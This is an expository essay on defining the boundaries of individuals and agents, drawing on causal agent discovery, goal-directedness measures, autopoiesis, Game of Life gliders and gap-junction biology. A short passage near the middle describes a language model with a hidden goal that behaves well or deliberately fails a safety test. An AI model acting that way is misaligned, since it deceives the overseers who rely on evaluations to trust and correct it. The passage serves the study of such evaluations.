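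Researchers can reduce the work by discarding any candidate with a part that affects nothing else in it, or that nothing else affects, because its Φ is zero. Marshall and colleagues also used an approximation that tries only cuts around single elements, which means 16 cuts instead of 254 for eight proteins. However, a border matters most when two tightly knit groups are weakly linked, and this shortcut could make such groups look more unified than they are. The least disruptive cut would run between the groups, and the shortcut doesn't try it.

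It is also unclear which measure to use. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures of integration on simulated networks of eight nodes and found that no two consistently agreed. They did not compare the borders each measure would give, but a border that appears under only one measure deserves some suspicion.

A different objection is that, under exclusion, an animal's cells can't count as wholes if the animal is the maximum, and ants can't if their colony is the maximum. In the yeast model, strict exclusion would keep the eight proteins and reject the group of three, even though those three do most to keep the cycle on course when an experimenter holds them fixed one at a time.

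Supporters of exclusion reply that without it, we would count the same causes once for each overlapping whole. They can add that a rejected group, such as the three yeast proteins, still counts as a joint mechanism within the larger whole. This reply may work for consciousness, if each experience has to belong to a single subject. It is less convincing for agents, because a soldier and her army can both pursue goals. Someone looking for agents would probably do better to keep all the local maxima, as Marshall and colleagues did.

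### Telling exact copies apart

Cutting a system shows what belongs together at one moment, but not which later thing an earlier thing has become. Doubrovinski addresses this in an unreviewed preprint dated 24 November 2026. He declares that an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, stated and proved the results. Claude also formulated the definitions, while he supplied several of the main ideas.

If two objects are exact copies, a description of one's contents also describes the other's, so measuring their contents cannot distinguish them. But altering one copy leaves the other as it was, so the copies differ in what each can affect.

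The preprint proves that a recording isn't enough to show whether one system can affect another. It describes two simulated worlds, each with two identical patterns that never change. In the first world, nothing ever moves. In the second, every cell also has a hidden layer, whose contents move one cell to the right at each step. The hidden layer is empty, so recordings of the two worlds are identical. But if an experimenter writes something into the hidden layer of the left-hand pattern, it later reaches the right-hand one.

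We also need to know how much of each change survives, not just which interventions have an effect. Suppose a row of ten cells, each holding eight bits, moves steadily to the right. One rule carries every cell's contents unchanged, so a change to the row can pass on up to 80 bits. Another keeps only whether each cell has an odd or even number of ones, so at most 10 bits get through. With suitable starting contents, both rules produce the same recording, and changes have effects in exactly the same places.

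Doubrovinski's definitions therefore combine interventions with a measure of information. He applies them to *cellular automata*, grids of cells that all update by the same rule. He counts bits by the length of the shortest program that produces a result, so he doesn't need probabilities for different histories. The main definitions all use a threshold of k bits:

- An earlier region *transmits* to a later one if a program of at most k bits can locate the later region, and if, for at least three-quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region, the later one reveals what the change was to within k bits.
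- An earlier region is *separated* from a later one if, for at least three-quarters of the changes, the later one reveals at most k bits about the change.
- A *lineage* is a series of regions, one for each time step, in which the contents change by at most k bits per step and every region transmits to all the later ones.

An individual at a given time is a group of lineages between which changes can pass. A *fission* is one individual becoming two, and a *fusion* is two becoming one. The family tree contains a loop when two lineages separate, exchange some of their contents and then separate again, as can happen when organisms recombine their genes.

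The main proof concerns the *parity rule* on a square grid. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. If only one cell is on, its four neighbours are on one step later and the original is off. After two steps, most of the effects cancel in pairs, leaving four cells on, each two places from the original. After four steps, there are also four cells on, each four places from the original.

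The same happens with larger patterns. A square q cells wide splits into four lineages that move north, south, east and west, and these are separate individuals by step q. From then on, each holds an exact copy of the original pattern at every step that is a power of two. They stay separate because they move apart at one cell per step, the fastest that any influence can travel, so a change to the eastern copy can never reach the western one. The split holds for thresholds from a small constant up to about q² bits, which is about 100 bits for a ten-by-ten square.

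This argument is short enough to check by hand, so the AI system's part in it is less of a worry. But it covers only the four lineages that the preprint singles out. It is still a conjecture that there are exactly four individuals among all the lineages descending from the square.

The method also doesn't show which square to start with. The parity rule copies every pattern in the same way, so no square stands out from others of the same size under the preprint's test for natural boundaries. The method can follow something through division and replacement, but in this example someone has to choose the first boundary.

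### The ship of Theseus

In an old puzzle, sailors replace the planks of Theseus's ship one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The puzzle is to decide which of the two is the ship of Theseus.

Doubrovinski treats this as fission. He argues that before the repairs, a change to the ship would carry over to both later ships, to one through the hull and to the other through the planks. Afterwards, changes to the stored planks affect only the rebuilt ship, and changes to the hull affect only the repaired one. So one individual has become two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

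The first step of this argument depends on how the sailors work. If someone carves a name into a plank before the sailors remove it, the name goes with the plank to the rebuilt ship. It reaches the repaired ship only if the sailors copy the carving onto the replacement. A bend in the keel might affect the shape of every new plank and so reach both ships. Whether there was one individual at the start therefore depends on which changes count and how much of each change has to survive. Even with a family tree of the ships, a court deciding who owns the ship would still have to choose between the two.

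### When nobody can intervene

Some interventions can't be carried out. An economist, for example, can't rerun a country's last ten years with one firm removed. Other interventions destroy the thing they test. Doubrovinski notes that if a membrane is just one more changeable part of a system, a random change to the region containing it will almost certainly break it open. The experimenter then learns how the inside behaves without a membrane. Doubrovinski suggests studying membranes that repair themselves, but hasn't yet constructed an example.

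An experimenter can often change the environment rather than the boundary itself. To check whether a bacterium's boundary leaks, she could vary the chemicals in the water while recording the state of the cell's surface, and see whether the interior responds in ways the surface doesn't explain. She could also destroy some cells from a culture in testing and keep their sister cells intact for comparison. With software, including AI models, she can experiment on an exact copy.

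If researchers can't intervene in a system directly, they may be able to intervene in a model of it. Marshall and colleagues did this with a model of a yeast cell whose connections earlier experiments had established, so their border is only as reliable as that model. In some simple cases intervention is unnecessary. Ay and Polani show that if a process is a single chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, information flow from past to future equals ordinary mutual information. The equality fails once the process has several interacting parts, and processes usually have several when someone is looking for a boundary.

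Accidents can also replace experiments. Suppose a stray error flips Left about once in a thousand steps, for reasons unrelated to either bit. A long recording would then show whether Right changes to match Left's new value or Left returns to its old one. The error has to be independent of the rest of the system, because a recording of a power cut that flipped both bits at once would not show which one copies the other.

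If no such accident happens, a recording of the matching bits is consistent with at least three wirings: both bits copy Left, both copy Right, or each keeps its own value and ignores the other, which would make them two separate systems. An investigator who can't intervene should report all three, since a longer recording of the same values would not rule any of them out.

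## Testing whether what lies inside the boundary is an agent

The stone on the hillside has a good boundary, but its behavior never depends on what that behavior achieves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of dependence as a test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider.

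A rock that blocks a pipe stops all the water as long as the pipe stays the same. To tell whether something produces such an effect by accident or on purpose, an experimenter has to change what its action leads to and see whether the action changes too.

### Turning rules into variables

An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from Mr Jones's sprinkler to his grass, but no variable for the equation that describes how grass responds to water. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, representing the rule that governs it. The grass's mechanism variable specifies how green the grass gets with and without watering. The sprinkler's specifies Mr Jones's policy, such as watering on every dry evening.

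The extra variables distinguish two kinds of intervention. If a neighbour paints Mr Jones's lawn green, she sets an ordinary variable on one occasion, and his policy stays the same. If she replaces the turf with grass that needs less water, she changes the grass's mechanism, and he would change his policy in response, which a timer would not do. MacDermott and colleagues therefore add an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's for Mr Jones, opposite in direction to the ordinary arrow from the sprinkler to the grass.

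### A mouse on the ice

In the main example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse's *utility*, a measure of how well it does, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter can change the ice, which is the mechanism of the mouse's position, or how she places the cheese, which is the mechanism of the mouse's utility. After each change, she repeats the trial until the mouse's habits settle.

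| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The discovery algorithm then has four steps.

1. **Find the arrows.** Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them, and see whether the other responds. The mouse's policy switches from right to left if the cheese moves, and also if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves. Its policy therefore gets an arrow from each of those mechanisms. Changing both at once would hide this, because right would again be the best choice.
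2. **Find what matters for its own sake.** Put the cheese on either side with equal probability, so that the mouse's position no longer affects its utility. The mouse now has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which means that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Nothing in the model lies beyond the utility, so there is nothing to cut there and that arrow survives.
3. **Check that the policy responds because of its effects.** Make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on either side with equal probability, whatever it chooses. It should now stop responding to where the cheese is. This step excludes rules that change for unrelated reasons, as a timer's might if summer heat warped its dial. An arrow that survives the second step and disappears in this one is a *terminal* arrow.
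4. **Label the agents.** A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, which runs from the utility's mechanism to the mouse's policy. The algorithm therefore finds one agent, which makes one decision and wants cheese.

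### Two agents in one learning program

The last step gives a way to count agents by their goals. Kenton and colleagues apply it to *actor-critic* programs, which learn from rewards and have two main parts. The critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action the actor picked. The critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², which is highest when its estimates are accurate.

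Suppose the program can pull a red or a blue lever, and the critic correctly estimates the rewards at 5 and 3. The actor pulls the red one. An experimenter then rewires the red lever to give 0. If she holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps pulling red, because it picks the lever with the higher estimate. The critic's estimate is then wrong by 5, which gives the critic a utility of −25. If she lets the critic learn, it lowers its estimate for red to 0, and the actor switches to blue.

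The critic's policy responds directly to how the world works, but the actor's responds only through the critic. A terminal arrow connects each of them to its own utility, and no terminal arrow links one pair to the other, so the algorithm finds two agents.

A coarser model that leaves out some of the variables contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as an accurate but less detailed description of the same program. They credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out a misleading simplification, a plausible-looking graph in which only the critic is an agent. Anyone who relied on that graph would wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence the world or its reward.

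Counting agents by their goals fails when separate agents share a goal. If a robot and a human have the same utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent, even when only the human knows what she prefers. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it in later work. An earlier test could help, since a boundary that screens the robot's internal states from the human's would show two candidate agents. Treating the pair as one agent might be enough to predict what they will do, but not to decide which of them is responsible for an accident.

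The algorithm can also miss an agent that acts through another agent's expectations. Suppose a teacher decides whether to check the homework only after her pupils have had the chance to do it. Her check on a given day comes too late to affect that day's homework, but her policy of checking does affect whether they do it. The proof behind the algorithm assumes that agents don't exploit this kind of influence. In a graph with this structure, the algorithm treats the teacher's decision as chance.

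### What the experimenter has to supply

The algorithm starts from a list of variables someone has already chosen, and leaving one out can change the labels. If the model omits the mouse's utility, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as a utility instead, and the mouse appears to want the right-hand square as an end in itself. If the model omits a decision, the variables that decision directly affects may look like decisions instead.

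Someone also has to say which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the definition does not determine which variables these are. They draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with and without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They also regard the method as theoretical rather than practical.

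That seems right for most natural systems. To guarantee a correct graph, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always choose the best available policy, that they don't switch between equally good ones without a reason, and that the experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any other. A program in a simulation may nearly meet these conditions. With an ant colony, nobody could make foraging have whatever effect they chose. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also report some that aren't there.

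The changes have to come from outside the system. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) makes this explicit by including in each causal system an agent that chooses the interventions. This agent needn't be human or intelligent, but nothing in the system may affect its behaviour. If the experimenter moved the cheese in response to the mouse's habits, she couldn't tell which of them was adapting to the other.

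The mouse experiment needs only a source of changes that the mouse doesn't affect, such as a pair of dice. It therefore doesn't have to use one agent to find another, which may seem circular. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) says Barandiaran and colleagues require an individual to distinguish itself from its surroundings because of a similar worry, that having an outside agent draw the line leads to an infinite regress.

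Finally, the system needs time to adapt. Suppose the cheese is now usually on the left. Until the mouse changes its policy, it gets the cheese in 30 per cent of trials instead of 70. A mouse that takes 50 trials to switch therefore gets about 20 fewer pieces than if it had switched at once. One that takes 500 trials gets about 200 fewer, and an experimenter who stopped after 100 trials would conclude that it was not an agent. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast and how well a system adapts, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

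### Policies that no longer change

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold and make the room even colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by the adaptation test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, they count the training of a learning program as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which stays the same when its actions start to have different effects.

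They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It explains why a thermostat seems to have a purpose. But it is an awkward way to draw boundaries, since the designer may have retired years ago and no longer affect the thermostat. She belongs inside the boundary when we want to explain why the thermostat behaves as it does, but not when we want to predict what it will do tomorrow.

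Evolution raises the same problem over longer periods. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Only the person would pass a test of adaptation that lasted one winter. A bacterium that swims by an inherited rule would probably fail too if someone changed what its movements did, although its descendants might pass. That would conflict with Barandiaran and colleagues' view that the bacterium itself is a full agent.

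It isn't always clear whether a policy is fixed, either. Suppose a finished program follows the rule "try both levers, then keep pulling the better one". If someone swaps the levers before the program starts, it will end up pulling a different one, though its rule hasn't changed. Whether the program has adapted depends on which changes of behaviour count as adaptation, as Abel and colleagues point out. For the adaptation test, it seems best to count any change that restores the outcome after its causes have changed. By that standard the lever program is an agent, even though nobody will update it, and the thermostat still isn't one.

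### Does a goal explain the behaviour better?

Other researchers ask whether a goal best explains what a system does. This follows Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which means predicting it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a system that an observer describes by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* is one that she describes by what it is trying to achieve. They give three examples:

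- For a falling stone, the device description is better. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.
- A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.
- The agent description is better for the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal is just to win.

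They treat the two descriptions as equally likely at the start, so that

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

In the experiment, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. Described as a device, it chooses each move based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lower number means a better explanation.

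| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description. The random path has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, though neither description fits it well. The test also classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls or ran in circles.

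On the third path, the result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. The agent description scores 30.30 when agents may change their goal along the way. Without that option, it scores 92.14 and the device description scores better, although the triangle moves in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' method. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that referring to a goal can't shorten it. And because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The method is also limited as a way to draw boundaries because it assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so it could compare candidate systems but doesn't produce them.

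Allowing every possible device also creates a technical problem. A device can be any program, including one that takes a goal and works out how to reach it. The description of an agent as a device is therefore never longer than the description of its goal plus the fixed length of that planning program, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time. That penalty alone could make nearly everything look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the computing time its planning takes. They therefore suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily as well.

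### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues also rely on prediction, but their result is a score rather than a probability. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The investigator picks a decision and a possible goal, then works out how systems pursuing that goal with different levels of competence would behave, assuming that they are otherwise as random as possible. She finds the level that predicts the real behaviour best and compares it with pure guessing. For one decision with n options,

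MEG = max E[ log π(D | observations) − log(1/n) ]

where D is the decision, π(D | observations) is the probability that the model gives to it, and E is the average over what the system really does. The maximum is over levels of competence. For several decisions, the terms are added up.

Their mouse sees where the cheese is and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average of the first logarithm is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the difference is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always walked away would score the same, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well.

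The score measures the evidence for a goal, not how hard a system is trying, and success is weaker evidence when it is easier to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated walker had to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was a single square, but only 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four.

An outcome the system can't affect always scores zero, which excludes many spurious goals. Another result connects the measure to Markov blankets. If some variables screen off a decision from a later outcome, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Researchers can therefore look for signs of agency close to the candidate's boundary, without following its effects as far as Wentworth proposed, but they may mistake an intermediate step for the final goal.

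MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the chosen variables. Any system without randomness gets the highest score if its own actions count as the goal. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if different first moves lead them into different situations. Combining the score with interventions might help, because a real goal should still predict behaviour when circumstances change.

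### Goals that fit anything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show why some restriction on goals is necessary. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. She may attribute to the system any combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings that would make its behaviour optimal.

They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system has no randomness, at least one interpretation makes its behaviour the only right choice. The theorist can say the system believes that acting differently even once would end all hope of success. A stone, for example, could be interpreted as believing that it can succeed only by lying still. Random behaviour can't be the only right choice, because it is a mixture of fixed policies that would each do equally well.

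McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. It rules out defining an agent as anything whose behaviour is optimal for some goal. It is less of a problem for tests that restrict the goals in advance. Orseau and colleagues considered only four balloons in their experiment, MacDermott and colleagues can exclude a system's own actions from its goal, and the adaptation test checks for a response to particular outcomes. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the kind of belief attributed to the stone would ever be a useful explanation, but their framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another.

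### Ability and hidden goals

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares what a language model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 on building a tower of a given height if it does its best with the measurements it has.

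*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with an unwanted goal could also behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves that goal. It proposes changing the environment in controlled ways and examining how the system represents its situation internally. Before examining those representations, researchers have to decide which components count as internal, so even this test of agency needs a provisional boundary.

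## Cells: boundaries that a system makes and repairs

A living cell's membrane is a clear first candidate for its boundary, because the cell makes it. Reactions inside the cell produce the membrane's fatty molecules, and the membrane stops the ingredients of those reactions from drifting away. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) proposed that all living things have this kind of circular organisation, which they called autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including a boundary, and those components keep the same processes going.

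Unlike the stone on the hillside, a cell makes and repairs its own boundary. The stone's outer layer stays in place because nothing has worn it away yet, whereas a cell that stopped making membrane would eventually lose it.

### A membrane on a grid

Varela and his co-authors illustrated the idea with a computer simulation. Particles move around a square grid and take part in three reactions:

K + 2S → K + L
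L → 2S
Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁

K is a catalyst, S is a substrate particle and L is a link. When two substrate particles meet next to the catalyst, they become a link, and the catalyst does not change. Links bond into chains, and any link can break back down into substrate. Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and the catalyst cannot.

In one run, the first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. By step 8 the chain had nearly surrounded the catalyst, but one link sat at too sharp an angle to bond with the next. That link fell apart at step 16, and the remaining links closed the ring.

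The ring needs constant repair. If it has 20 links and each has a 1 per cent chance of decaying at every step, a new hole opens every five steps on average. The catalyst keeps making links that can't get out, so spare ones collect inside the ring. Sooner or later one drifts into the hole and bonds there.

The repair depended on a rule missing from the published description. Barry McMullin and Varela reported in 1997 that the original program prevented free links from bonding to each other when they were close to the chain. Without that rule, the free links bonded to each other inside the ring and few were left to fill holes.

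### Closure of constraints

Autopoiesis is hard to use as a test because many natural processes are cycles. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea forms the clouds that produce rain. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory gives no clear way to tell such a cycle from an organism. They propose looking for the cycle among a cell's *constraints* rather than among its materials.

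A constraint is something that changes how a process goes and comes out of it unaltered. More exactly, C is a constraint on the process A → B over a time τ if A becomes B differently when C acts on it, and the features of C responsible for the difference are the same after τ as before. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because it changes shape during the reaction but has its old shape back by the end. The molecules it works on are not constraints, because the reaction uses them up.

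Most constraints wear out over longer times. If a second constraint channels the process that makes or repairs the first, then the first *depends* on the second. The test for closure then goes as follows:

1. List the processes in the candidate and the structures that constrain each one.
2. For each structure, find the process that makes or repairs it, and the structures that constrain that process.
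3. Keep only structures that depend directly on another structure in the list and also help to produce another. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
4. Check that the remaining structures don't split into two separate loops.

If anything is left, it is *organisationally closed*. This kind of closure depends on which parts make which, not on how well a system's state predicts its next state.

For a bacterium, a very short list might look like this.

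| Structure | Process it constrains | Structures that help to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | joining amino acids into proteins | enzymes, existing ribosomes |
| Enzymes | turning food into amino acids, lipids and RNA | ribosomes |
| Transport proteins | movement of food through the membrane | ribosomes |
| Membrane | spread of molecules out of the cell | enzymes that make lipids |

The membrane, ribosomes, enzymes and transport proteins all pass. The membrane keeps in the amino acids that ribosomes use to build enzymes, and some of those enzymes make lipids for the membrane. The transport proteins bring in the food needed to make both the enzymes and the lipids. Sugar fails at the first step because the cell uses it up. The wall of the culture flask is a constraint because it keeps the food from flowing away, but the bacterium doesn't make the flask, so it belongs to the environment.

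A closed system can therefore rely on outside constraints as well as outside food. An observer also has to follow the system for long enough to see the whole loop, because an enzyme may finish a reaction in milliseconds but last for hours. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio would include processes lasting from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life.

The water cycle fails because rain, rivers and clouds turn into one another but don't constrain one another. The slope of the ground directs the river, and the cycle would exist even if the river never altered its bed. The 1974 simulation also seems to fail. Nothing in it makes or repairs the catalyst, so the catalyst drops out at the third step, and the chain then has no other structure to depend on. The program shows how a boundary can maintain itself, but it starts with the catalyst, the most important part of its chemistry,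 already in place.

### A virus and a candle flame

Outside a cell, a virus particle consists mainly of a genome in a protein shell, or capsid. The capsid protects the genome, but no process in the particle makes or repairs either one, so the particle lacks closure.

The answer is less clear once the virus is inside a host. The RNA of a poliovirus serves directly as the instructions for its proteins, one of which is an enzyme that copies the RNA. The RNA constrains the production of the enzyme, and the enzyme constrains the production of more RNA, so the two appear to form a small closed loop. The host's ribosomes assemble the enzyme, but a closed system can rely on constraints that it doesn't make. A strict reading of the test would therefore admit the poliovirus only while it is multiplying. The biologist Patrick Forterre has similarly proposed that the living form of a virus is the infected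 cell. *Viruses as Living Systems* argues for counting viruses as living even though they need a host to reproduce.

A candle flame does more to maintain itself than a virus particle does. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Bickhard's description of how a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, turns wax into vapour that feeds it, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste.

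Nearly all of the flame's structures, though, come from outside. The candlemaker supplied the wick, and the wax is fuel. The only constraint the flame could be said to produce is its overall pattern of heat and flow. Closure needs at least two constraints that produce each other, so the flame does not have closure. Researchers disagree about whether it has even one such constraint. Some hold that the pattern helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. Others hold that outside conditions fully determine the pattern, and that observers who call it a cause are projecting. Mossio and Bich accept that if the pattern does maintain itself, a flame has a purpose of its own in a minimal sense.

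### The glider

Real cells have too many parts for anyone to list them all. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has instead studied self-maintenance in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that fits in a three-by-three box. It goes through four shapes and then returns to the original one, one square further along the diagonal. ConwayLife's *Glider* page lists it as the smallest and most common travelling pattern in the game.

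Beer draws the glider's boundary around its "on" squares and the "off" squares that touch them. He includes the "off" squares because the glider would not keep its shape without them. Each of the glider's shapes therefore contains 22 squares, 5 on and 17 off. The boundary is defined by the pattern rather than by a fixed part of the grid, so it moves with the glider.

Twenty-four squares touch the outside of the glider's margin and can affect it at the next step. Each can be on or off, so each shape of the glider has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible surroundings. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer separates the surroundings that destroy the glider from those that don't, then maps how the glider reacts to the ones it survives.

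The simplest disturbances can be worked out by hand. If exactly one of the 24 squares is on, it has no neighbours that are on, so it will turn off at the next step. It can do harm only by changing the next state of a square in the margin. A margin square that already has two "on" neighbours would gain a third and turn on when it should stay off. One that already has three would gain a fourth and stay off when it should turn on.

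| Shape of the glider | Disturbances with no effect on it | Disturbances that leave no glider at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Three "on" squares in a line | 13 | 11 |
| No three in a line | 14 | 10 |

Each shape occurs twice in the cycle, once as a mirror image. Over a full cycle, 54 of the 96 single-square disturbances have no effect on the glider, and the other 42 break it up at once. Most of the dangerous squares are on its leading sides.

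Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derive the limits of what the glider can survive from the way it maintains itself. A biologist would normally find such limits by testing the organism, and a modeller would stipulate them. In very small grids, the glider's surroundings can also be followed completely, and Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, works out every "life" a glider could have there, given how it and its environment change each other.

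This is an unusually complete account of a boundary, but the glider is a poor model of a cell in that it doesn't repair damage from any of the 96 disturbances. The simulated membrane from 1974, by contrast, can lose a link and recover. The glider also does nothing to avoid the squares that would destroy it, so its survival gives little evidence of agency.

### When cells share their insides

In an animal's body, channels called gap junctions connect the insides of many neighbouring cells. Ions and small molecules pass through them without entering the space between the cells. Michael Levin, a biologist, argued in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) that these channels can merge small agents into a larger one.

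Levin's argument depends on whether a cell can tell where a signal came from. When a molecule binds to a receptor on its surface, the cell can treat the signal as external. But a calcium ion that arrives through a gap junction is indistinguishable from one the cell released itself. Suppose exactly one of two cells has been injured, with equal probability, and injury raises calcium. If the cells are separate, the calcium level in either one gives a full bit of information about which was injured. If open gap junctions raise the level equally in both, it gives none. Levin thinks that cells which can't distinguish their own past from their neighbours' will act as one unit. He measures an agent's size by the largest goals it can pursue, in space and time, and the goals of connected cells can extend to the shape of a whole organ.

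His laboratory's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had cut off the heads and tails of worms and put the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for three days. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at both ends, and most of the others grew into worms that looked normal. When the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter grew two heads, whereas an untreated worm almost always grows one. If the proportion stayed the same at every later cut, 42 per cent of these worms would still look normal after three cuts (0.75³).

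Octanol affects cells in other ways, but in a 2010 study Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues had already traced the effect to three gap-junction proteins. The two-headed worms in that study kept two heads through later rounds of regeneration without further treatment.

The experiments are good evidence that gap junctions help a fragment settle on one body plan, and that a brief disturbance can change the plan permanently. They are weaker evidence about how many agents there are. The normal-looking worms had been out of the octanol for weeks when the researchers cut them again, so their cells had presumably reconnected, but a quarter still grew two heads. Something stored in the tissue had changed. This could be described as a larger agent with an altered goal, or as a tissue whose signals for "head" and "tail" have shifted. Both descriptions fit the observed proportions of one-headed and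 two-headed worms.

Levin extends the account to cancer. He suggests that when a cell loses its connections, it goes back to pursuing the goals of a single cell, such as dividing and moving towards food, and treats the rest of the body as its environment. On this view, the cell's self has shrunk, but the cell is no more selfish than before. Many tumours do have fewer working gap junctions than healthy tissue. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin found that tadpoles carrying cancer-causing genes developed fewer tumour-like growths if the researchers altered the voltage across their cells' membranes.

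But Matthias Osswald and colleagues found in 2015 that the cells of certain brain tumours connect to one another through long tubes with gap junctions, and that the connected cells survive radiotherapy better. Levin could reply that such a tumour is a new agent of intermediate size. That may be right, but if both lost and added connections count as evidence for his account, it needs an independent way to measure the goals.

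Gap junctions connect heart muscle cells so closely that they contract together, but hardly anyone would call a heart an agent for that reason. Cells also keep some control over these junctions. When calcium floods a damaged cell, its gap junctions tend to close, which protects its neighbours. Connected cells therefore still seem to have selective boundaries.

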